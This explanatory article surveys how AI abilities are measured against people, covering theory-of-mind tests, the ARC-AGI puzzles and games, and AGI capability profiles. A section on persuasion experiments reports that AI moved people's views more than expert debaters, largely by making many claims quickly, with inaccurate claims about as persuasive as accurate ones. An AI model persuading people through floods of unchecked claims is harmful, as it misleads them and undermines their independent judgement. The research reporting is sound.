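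The stories never mention what Mary sees or thinks, so answering correctly requires knowing that nobody can see through a Pringles can. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The table gives the results for six of the 21 models, roughly in order of release.

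| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Nearly every model correctly answers that Mary is unaware of the mould, yet many predict that she will report it, and most then answer that she was unreasonable to pay. A score of 15 per cent is too far below chance to result from random error. The model's answers are consistently based on what the reader knows instead of what Mary knows, which is close to the mistake a three-year-old makes about Sally.

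The last four models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They do better on average than the other two, but progress has not been steady. GPT-5, from August 2025, did worse on both of the harder questions than o1-preview, which OpenAI released about a year earlier. Letting o1 think longer raised its scores by only about a point. Newer models may well have closed the gap, but the results up to GPT-5 show no clear trend to extrapolate from.

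GPT-4o's reasoning on one story suggests why thinking longer helps so little. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake was dangerous and that the neighbour would put safety first, so it predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. Its reasoning never addressed whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

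Gu and colleagues got much larger gains by putting the model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt as a reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 96.9 per cent on predicting what the person would do and 84.1 per cent on judging whether it was reasonable. GPT-4o also improved a lot at predicting behaviour, but reached only 42.2 per cent at judging it. At least for Claude, then, the main problem was failing to bring up a fact it already had. Chatbots made a similar mistake when they recommended walking to the car wash despite having the information that the car has to be there.

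The results on the reasonableness question are somewhat suspect, though, because "Was that reasonable?" can also mean "Was that a good idea?", and buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea. Training that makes models alert to danger could also push them towards calling animal control. The question about what Mary will do is less ambiguous, so the smaller drop on that question is more trustworthy.

The same unevenness appears when a test is hard for people. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* tests nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben wants Carla to believe, up to six levels deep. GPT-4 performed at the level of adults on these tasks, but on SimpleToM a version of GPT-4 got 19.5 per cent of the judgements about people like Mary right. This contrast fits the mild version of Moravec's paradox.

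### Stories that nobody has published

Models can memorise a published test, so Ullman declined to provide a systematic set of altered stories. FANToM, from 2023, is one attempt to get round this problem. It replaces the short story with a long conversation that people join and leave, so that each of them misses something different. It then tests the same missing information with several kinds of question, such as what one participant believes about the topic, who could answer a question about it and who knows a given fact. A model that has tracked who was present should get all of these right, whereas one that relies on a pattern from familiar stories may get one right and another wrong.

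ExploreToM, from 2024, is a program that writes new stories, which a model can't have memorised, and searches for ones that a particular model gets wrong. Low scores are partly a result of this selection, as with the car-wash traps. Such a test can show that a weakness exists, but it is poor at showing how often the weakness would matter. It can also stop working, because a company can train its next model on as many of these stories as it likes.

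### Changing people's minds

Influencing a real person who can answer back might be a better test of psychological reasoning than answering questions about fictional characters like Sally and Mary, and AI does very well at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

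In the first two experiments, AI moved people's views by about 14 points compared with the control group. Randomly chosen online workers moved them by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers, tested in the third experiment, by 6.9. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, chose their topics, were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved views by 8.3 points. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This raised their result to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

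In the fourth experiment, participants had a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the share donated by 21.3 percentage points and the canvassers increased it by 6.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

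The experiments suggest that the AI was persuasive because it made many claims quickly, not necessarily because it understood people's minds. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

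The researchers had also told the AI to persuade by providing information, not by working out what each person cared about. Human persuaders who relied more on stories, open questions or the other person's values did no better than those who relied on facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports mixed results from studies of tailoring messages to the individual. In one study, messages that AI tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but a larger set of experiments found only small effects.

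Making many claims can therefore partly substitute for understanding the listener. A canvasser with time for a dozen claims has to guess which ones will matter to the listener. An AI that makes 37 is more likely to include one that matters without having to guess. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, along with two simpler ones, that each claim adds a little or that a long list makes a case look strong.

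But volume can't explain everything. The slowed-down AI had no advantage in length or speed, and it still matched some of the best debaters in the world after they had been coached, so its choice of what to say must have been about as good as theirs. It is unclear whether that took insight into the person or just good arguments about the policy, because the same arguments may work on most people. Testing this would require a task in which the persuader fails unless it first discovers what a particular person believes or wants. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) moves in this direction with MindGames, a multi-step persuasion task.

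An Oxford ethics committee approved these experiments, although Marcus remarked that an ethics board would stop a robot from experimenting on people. The models were not learning from the results, but they could have been. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work, does not allow most of the transcripts to be shared, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

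### Inference or familiar patterns

All these results have two possible explanations. Language models may infer what people believe and want, and use this to predict what those people will do. Or the models may have learned how people in stories usually behave, which is often enough to give the same answer. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) judge the evidence mixed and note that the growing number of tests has not led to agreement.

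Kosinski argues that language models really do infer mental states, because what people write depends on what they think and feel, so predicting their words requires modelling those processes. He told PsyPost, in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), that language models are "in essence, models of the human mind". But Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) point out in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that text records what people do but rarely the thoughts behind it, and that much social life takes place in private and leaves little trace online. A model could therefore become very good at predicting what people write in common situations without learning why they write it.

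Ullman goes further and argues that even a model that passed every test might lack theory of mind, because people judge a mind partly by the process behind its behaviour. For example, nobody feels rude for ignoring a recorded voice that says "have a nice day". The point is fair for recordings, but it means that no test score could settle whether a model has theory of mind. Marcus's forecast is about what AI can do, and for predicting that, it is more useful to ask whether a model's success will carry over to situations unlike those it has seen.

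Here the two readings do make different predictions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, propose testing whether a model has an account of how mental states cause behaviour that is consistent across different kinds of situation, even if it differs from the account people have. They think GPT-4o lacks such an account.

A similar test could give Mary an unusual reason not to know about the mould, then change a single fact so that she does know. If the model is reasoning from her beliefs, its answers about what she knows, what she will do and whether she was reasonable should all change together, whether the story is set in a supermarket, a hospital or a game with made-up rules. If it relies on familiar patterns, its answer about her knowledge may change while the others stay the same, and which answers change will vary with the setting.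 The SimpleToM scores for models up to GPT-5 look more like reliance on familiar patterns, while GPT-4's sensitivity to what a speaker probably knew in the faux pas stories looks more like inference. People would have to take the same test, since they also fail some stories that seem too easy to get wrong.

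## Recognising patterns and inferring new rules

Pattern recognition draws on many examples, whereas rule induction means inferring an unfamiliar rule from only a few and applying it to a new case. Machines have been good at recognising patterns for years, but until recently they were bad at inferring new rules. A similar distinction applies to reasoning about people, since a model that gives the right answer about Mary may have worked out what she knows, or it may have read enough stories like hers.

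### Rulers and coloured shapes

Melanie Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes a neural network trained on photographs to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. According to a 2018 paper, it became highly accurate. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the photographs of malignant lesions but not benign ones.

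The network learned to use rulers as a clue because they went with the label in that set of pictures, although nobody intended it to. Successful pattern recognition works the same way. The network learns whatever goes with the label, and if the photographs are varied enough, that will mostly be the lesion. Mitchell, who distrusts comparisons between AI and human performance, quotes a report in Nature that AI systems very nearly match or exceed people at tasks including image classification.

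Rule induction looks more like the puzzle below. The letters stand for red, blue and green cells, and the dots for empty ones. Two examples show a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to the third grid.

```
Example 1                Example 2                Test
R R . .     R R . .      . . R R     . . . .      B B B .
R R . B  →  R R . .      G . . .  →  G . . .      . . . .  →  ?
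. . . .     . . . .      G . . .     G . . .      R . . G
B . . .     . . . .      G G G .     G G G .      R . . .
```

In the first example, the red block stays and two blue cells vanish, so the rule could be "keep red", "delete blue" or "delete single cells". The second example rules out all three, because a red shape of two cells vanishes. "Keep the largest shape" fits both examples, so the answer is the blue bar on its own.

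More photographs, with rulers beside both benign and malignant lesions, would have fixed the skin-lesion network. Adding examples would not help much with these puzzles, because the rule can change from one to the next. A system trained on more examples of "keep the largest shape" might next have to move the shapes as if gravity pulled them down.

### From grids to games

Puzzles of this kind make up ARC-AGI-1, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus). Its grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as what counts as an object and some simple geometry, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper by the organisation that now runs the tests. Every puzzle is different, so nobody can pass by memorising answers.

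ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires more reasoning per puzzle. Several rules may apply in sequence, or the solver may have to work out what a symbol in the grid means. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), each step depends on the previous result, so guessing the final grid without carrying out the steps is nearly impossible. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

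ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

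The older tests supply examples chosen to reveal the rule, whereas a player of the games has to produce examples by pressing a key and watching what happens. Marcus thought this kind of learning would give robots an advantage with objects, although a wrong move in the games doesn't cause any physical damage.

### What "solvable by humans" means

Ordinary people score much less than 100 per cent on the ARC Prize Foundation's tests. Many people assume otherwise because the foundation describes the tests as 100 per cent solvable by humans. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, cites an independent study of the original test in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 76 per cent on the training puzzles and 64 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles. Another post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, gives the human average on ARC-AGI-2 as 60 per cent.

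The foundation paid members of the public about $130 to try the games in a 90-minute session at a testing centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and a game went into the test only if at least two of them finished every level. The 100 per cent figure therefore applies to the games that passed this selection.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of the 14 who tried another did. Overall, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42 per cent.

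### The scores since 2020

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in the 2024 contest was 55.5 per cent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. That year's breakthrough was training the model a little further on the examples in each puzzle. Reasoning models then did much better, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports.

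Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-2. In April 2025, o3 scored about 3 per cent at its medium setting. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent in July 2026, about 30 percentage points above the human average.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 need some explanation, because they depend on how many moves a player makes. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. A level's score is the square of the baseline divided by the system's own number of moves:

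score = (baseline moves ÷ system's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline earns only 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels count for nothing, and there is a small bonus for beating the baseline. (The foundation originally used the second-best player as its baseline and changed to the median in April 2026, which raised scores slightly.)

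| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The scores come from private games that ARC Prize does not share with the companies, though testing a model through its company's servers carries a small risk of leaks. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.50 per cent was very poor, but it does not mean that the model could finish only one level in 200, because the scoring heavily penalises inefficient play.

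Comparing 62.7 per cent with "100 per cent for humans" makes Astra look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games under the same formula. The private games are harder, so the average tester would probably score lower on them.

### The harness

ARC Prize published a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra on the same day as its 62.7 per cent, for the same games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. A language model only receives input and produces output, so the harness has to show it the current state of the game, pass on its move, and control how much of the earlier play it can see on its next turn.

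ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every company's models. The harness lets a model keep any notes it writes, but as OpenAI explained in July, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time from its notes and a record of past moves. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest parts too.

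The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the company built for its own products. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises old material instead of deleting it when space runs out. OpenAI had already tried both changes with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

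ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2 per cent on the Standard harness and 96.7 per cent on the adapter. There should be little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so better handling of a long history may explain much of the gain. The adapter's best run cost roughly $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness.

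Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The comparison is wrong because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

Either number is defensible. ARC Prize wants one plain set-up so that it can compare companies fairly, and it thinks a future AGI should cope with that set-up. OpenAI wants the test to match the way people use its models. Even the plain set-up may not treat every company alike. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older kind of interface that lacked features available to Claude. This makes the July scores in the table a little less comparable than they look.

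The adapter's figure seems fairer for comparing a machine with a person, because the people in the testing centre did not forget their reasoning after every move. Keeping a record of one's own thoughts also differs from getting help with the game, which some harnesses provide. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent on a variant of a public game without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with a Duke University harness developed on a few other public games. On a different game, it scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such specially engineered harnesses are a poor way to measure progress, because their benefits do not carry over reliably.

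The top scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* call for the same caution. In July 2026, a custom system called Tycho had a reported score of 100 per cent there, but this was on the public games, which anyone can study. ARC Prize has released a program that also gets 100 per cent on those games by replaying human players' moves.

### A gap that lasted about six months

Some people drew broad conclusions from the low scores in spring 2026. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* argued that the scores exposed a fundamental gap between people and current models. ARC Prize itself expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing humans from AI, because even a system that solved a game might need to explore far more than a person.

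On the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline excludes everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

This matters for the argument that intelligence has several dimensions. A large gap in March 2026 was good evidence that models' abilities were uneven at the time, but a poor guide to which ability would reach the human level last or how long that would take. Anyone ranking abilities that spring would probably have placed learning the rules of an unfamiliar game among the hardest for AI.

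But some gaps last longer. ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years while language models grew enormously, and models without the newer reasoning methods still did badly on it in March 2026. Some people had said that larger models alone would not solve it, and they seem to have been right, but AI did solve it once companies found another method. How long a gap lasts therefore depends partly on whether somebody finds the right method, which is hard to predict from a score.

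The choice of tests also exaggerates the swings. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test built this way will show a big gap between humans and AI at release. It also gives companies a well-known target, so scores on it may improve faster than abilities that have no contest.

Some of the human advantage in these games may have come from seeing shapes and handling space rather than from inferring rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) made text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings of characters in place of grids, and people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This evidence is rough, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial and the text versions could not copy their logic exactly. The Duke result suggests that spatial perception mattered less, since Claude Opus 4.6 could evidently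 read a grid well enough to win once it had the right strategy.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can answer the puzzle above correctly with the wrong rule, and the real tests have the same flaw. Suppose a solver decides that the rule is "keep any shape with three or more cells". This fits both examples and gives the correct answer, although the intended rule was "keep the largest shape". The mistake would show only on a grid with two large shapes, or with none.

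Mitchell argues that most AI tests report only accuracy, the share of questions a system gets right. A high score may mean that the system has the ability being tested, has seen similar questions before, or has found a shortcut like the ruler. Her example is GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design control experiments that rule out such alternative explanations, and she argues that AI researchers have generally not adopted this practice.

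Gemini 3 Deep Think's training data very probably included a lot of data from the ARC grid puzzles. When ARC Prize tested the model, it presented the grids as tables of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours it uses. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colours for those numbers.

A company can benefit from this without having the private puzzles. It can repeatedly have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, a new one is likely to resemble one the model has trained on. The test still appears to measure rule induction, but the model can increasingly pass it by pattern recognition. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not companies intended it.

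Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the company's own account, describes a network with 75 million parameters (adjustable numbers; GPT-3 had about 175 billion) that was trained only on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. With two guesses per puzzle, it solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, more than the crowd-workers' 64 per cent. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored about 17 per cent. The network has surely learned something about grids, but it cannot do the many other things that a person who solves these puzzles can do.

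One way to check for such shortcuts is to change a question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Mitchell describes how researchers at Apple did this with primary-school arithmetic. In their best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis is irrelevant, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A solver that has learned to use every number in a word problem might subtract the five and answer 185. All the models that Apple tested did substantially worse on problems with such irrelevant details than on the originals.

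Mitchell dates that finding to 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well today's models do arithmetic. But the weakness has not entirely gone away. When chatbots in 2026 recommended walking to the car wash, they also gave too much weight to an irrelevant number.

Completing a whole game with the wrong rule is harder, because the later levels build on the earlier ones. BestHub's article describes Claude Opus finishing the first level of a game in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported the character. The model failed the next level, which required matching shapes precisely, because that belief was no longer good enough. Its mistaken belief would not have been apparent from an accuracy score for the first level alone.

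By the same reasoning, Astra's result is better evidence than a high score on the grids. Astra finished nearly every level of 55 unfamiliar games in about half the usual number of moves, which would be hard to do while badly misunderstanding how they worked. Its notes support this reading. They record where objects are, what each control does and which changes to make in which order, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In a separate run where it could write programs, Astra wrote one to find its way through a maze, others to handle fights and moving guards, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

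That leaves some room for Mitchell's doubt. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, but a model may still have practised on many other games of the same general type. ARC Prize also notes that its games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. Like the kiwi problem, a control experiment could include an irrelevant detail: researchers could take a game that Astra has already won, add an object that has no effect, and see whether Astra plays worse.

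People may also rely on lucky shortcuts in these games, so it would help to know how they play. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026) provides recordings of people thinking aloud while they play ARC-AGI-3, alongside records of language models playing. Researchers have marked where each player's idea of the game changes and how players recover from mistakes. They can therefore compare the rules that people and models infer, even when both win.

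## Measuring an AI system's profile against people

Scores on different tests are hard to compare because one test may be harder than another. Researchers who want to compare a system's abilities with one another therefore usually compare each ability with people's first. This produces a capability profile, which shows the system's scores on several dimensions side by side instead of combining them into one number.

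Researchers can build a profile by awarding points for each ability, ranking the system among a sample of adults, or measuring how far its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. The choice greatly affects how close a system appears to be to AGI.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, divides each into narrower ones, and makes each broad ability worth 10 points, so an AGI would score 100 per cent.

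| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total was roughly double that of the 2023 version of GPT-4, but 12 of the 30 extra points came from processing images and sound, which the earlier model could not do. GPT-5 gained 4 points for visual processing, 6 for auditory processing and 2 for holding images, or a mix of images and sounds, in working memory. Most of the other gains were in mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing.

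The framework is a list of tasks, with examples and often a pass mark on an existing benchmark, and anyone can do the grading. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues test induction with two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out which pattern completes a grid. A system gets no points for scoring below the human median, half the points for scoring between the median and the 90th percentile, and full points above that. About nine people in ten would miss full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 per cent describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, a higher standard than having a degree. An ordinary graduate would also score less than 100 per cent, so GPT-5's score of 57 per cent does not mean that it was 57 per cent of the way to matching one.

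### What the zeros mean

Theory of mind is worth 2 points, as part of on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-4 scored 0 and GPT-5 scored 2. To earn the points, a system must match human accuracy on two benchmarks, with at least 87.5 per cent on FANToM, which uses a long conversation that people join and leave, and at least 85.4 per cent on ToMBench. There is no partial credit, so GPT-4's zero doesn't show that it had no theory of mind. In Strachan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 did at least as well as people on most of the tests.

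GPT-5's full marks are also less impressive than they look. The sample question for this entry asks whether Mary is aware of the mould in her can of Pringles, which is the easy part of the SimpleToM story. GPT-5 did much worse on the other two questions, so if the entry had required a pass mark on those, GPT-5 would probably have scored zero as well.

Visual reasoning is also worth 2 points, and both models got zero. It covers skills such as rotating and folding shapes in the mind, reading charts and choosing the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. To earn any points, a system must score above 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading the hands of a clock. GPT-4 failed because it could not process images. GPT-5 can, and may have failed all five benchmarks or only one, so it could have improved a lot on GPT-4 and still scored zero.

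GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is more informative, because the 10 points available are spread over nine kinds of task. In a typical task, the tester gives the system a phone number, a 3,000-word story or the names of some cartoon aliens, and asks about them in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Other tasks test whether the system still follows a user's instructions, such as always using the Oxford comma, after a week. The system is not allowed to use external tools.

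GPT-5 has full marks for theory of mind and none for visual reasoning, but neither entry matches the abilities in Marcus's forecast very well, so the table is a weak test of it. Visual reasoning includes reading clocks, while physical reasoning is scattered across the framework. Some of it comes under general knowledge, where a sample question asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and both models got full marks for common sense. Some comes under visual perception, where scoring over 85 per cent on *IntPhys 2* is one of several conditions for the last 2 points. The framework leaves out motor skills and touch. Psychological reasoning is scattered too, with empathy under common sense and the recognition of facial expressions under visual processing.

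The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably recover some of the 3 points that GPT-5 lost in on-the-spot reasoning. It lost two for induction and one for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player must work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate these tasks to the ARC puzzles and games, on which models have since improved greatly. The ARC results are much weaker evidence about memory, which was GPT-5's largest gap.

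### Adding, multiplying or taking the weakest

Hendrycks and colleagues add up points across abilities, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. They acknowledge that a system that is perfect on nine abilities but cannot store memories would score 90 per cent, even though this defect would severely limit what it could do. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is hard to reconcile with a simple sum. To address this, they publish the whole profile along with the total.

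Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for changing the calculation instead. With each ability as a percentage, the sum of the points equals the ordinary average. Two stricter options are the minimum, which is simply the lowest score, and the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) ÷ 10

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

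A single zero makes the product zero, however high the other nine scores are. The table compares the three methods on real and invented profiles.

| Profile | Sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on nine abilities, 0 out of 10 on memory storage | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect on nine abilities, 1 out of 10 on memory storage | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with 3 out of 10 on memory storage | 60 | 54 | 30 |

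Raising the first system's memory score from 0 to 1 raises its geometric mean from 0 to 79. A zero therefore lowers the mean far more than a score just above zero does, which is awkward when a zero may only mean that the system narrowly missed a pass mark.

The last row adapts Fourati's example of a successor to GPT-5 that has a modest memory and no other improvement. Its overall score barely rises if the entries are summed, but goes from zero to more than halfway up the scale if the geometric mean is used. People who agree on every entry in the profile could therefore still disagree widely about how much progress it represents.

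Fourati's own measure is a compromise. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

averageₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls further it approaches the minimum. Fourati averages the results for every p from 1 to −1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent and GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent.

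These figures depend on an arbitrary choice about zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks and reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, although the exact value is 0. Replacing the zero with 1 per cent would raise the geometric mean to about 39 and the final score from 24 to about 36. The framework's memory tests are too coarse to distinguish a millionth from a hundredth, so at least 12 points of the final score depend on an unmeasured value.

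As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that 24 per cent is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10 to 18 per cent depending on the version. This is weak support because the two percentages are on different scales and ARC-AGI-2 tests only one kind of reasoning. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but that score is not evidence that its abilities are 90 per cent balanced.

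The stricter methods also give strange results for people. A well-educated adult who was born deaf and uses sign language might score zero on auditory processing, which covers recognising speech, speaking in a natural voice, and judging rhythm and music. The sum could still be as high as 90, but the minimum and the geometric mean would be zero. Nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Fourati's argument is more convincing about memory, because many other abilities depend on storing new information. A weakest-link rule therefore needs to specify which abilities are essential and for what, which a list of ten equally weighted abilities doesn't do.

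Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to give every broad ability the same weight, because they aren't sure that on-the-spot reasoning is as good a predictor of performance on other tests for AI as it is for people. That is reasonable, but it has some odd consequences. A natural and responsive voice is worth 3 points, one more than theory of mind, and speed is worth as much as all of on-the-spot reasoning. Counting only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning would give GPT-5 90 per cent, while counting only the other six abilities would give it 35 per cent.

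### Ranking a system among adults

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) do not use a total score. They say that earlier attempts, including the Hendrycks score, neither cover the full breadth of human thinking nor compare systems properly with people.

Their framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting a habit). The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others.

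The first step is to test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and include some that are easy for people but hard for machines. They should also be private, so that no system can have trained on the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about this and advise graders to rephrase questions, but several of their pass marks are based on benchmarks that anyone can download.

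Next, a large sample of adults takes the same tests, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. A system that beats 700 of 1,000 people on memory and 200 on attention is at the 70th percentile on memory and the 20th on attention.

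Percentiles put every faculty on the same scale, which points and raw accuracy do not. But when nearly everyone gets a perfect score, as adults do on simple false-belief stories, a single mistake can put a system near the bottom. Percentiles also don't distinguish a system slightly better than the best person from one that is vastly better. Burnell and colleagues recommend showing the uncertainty around each score, since the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

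They suggest that a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. This is a higher standard than matching a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real figure must be higher, but it can't exceed half. Their most demanding example is a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, but even that system could be outperformed on at least one faculty by up to one person in ten.

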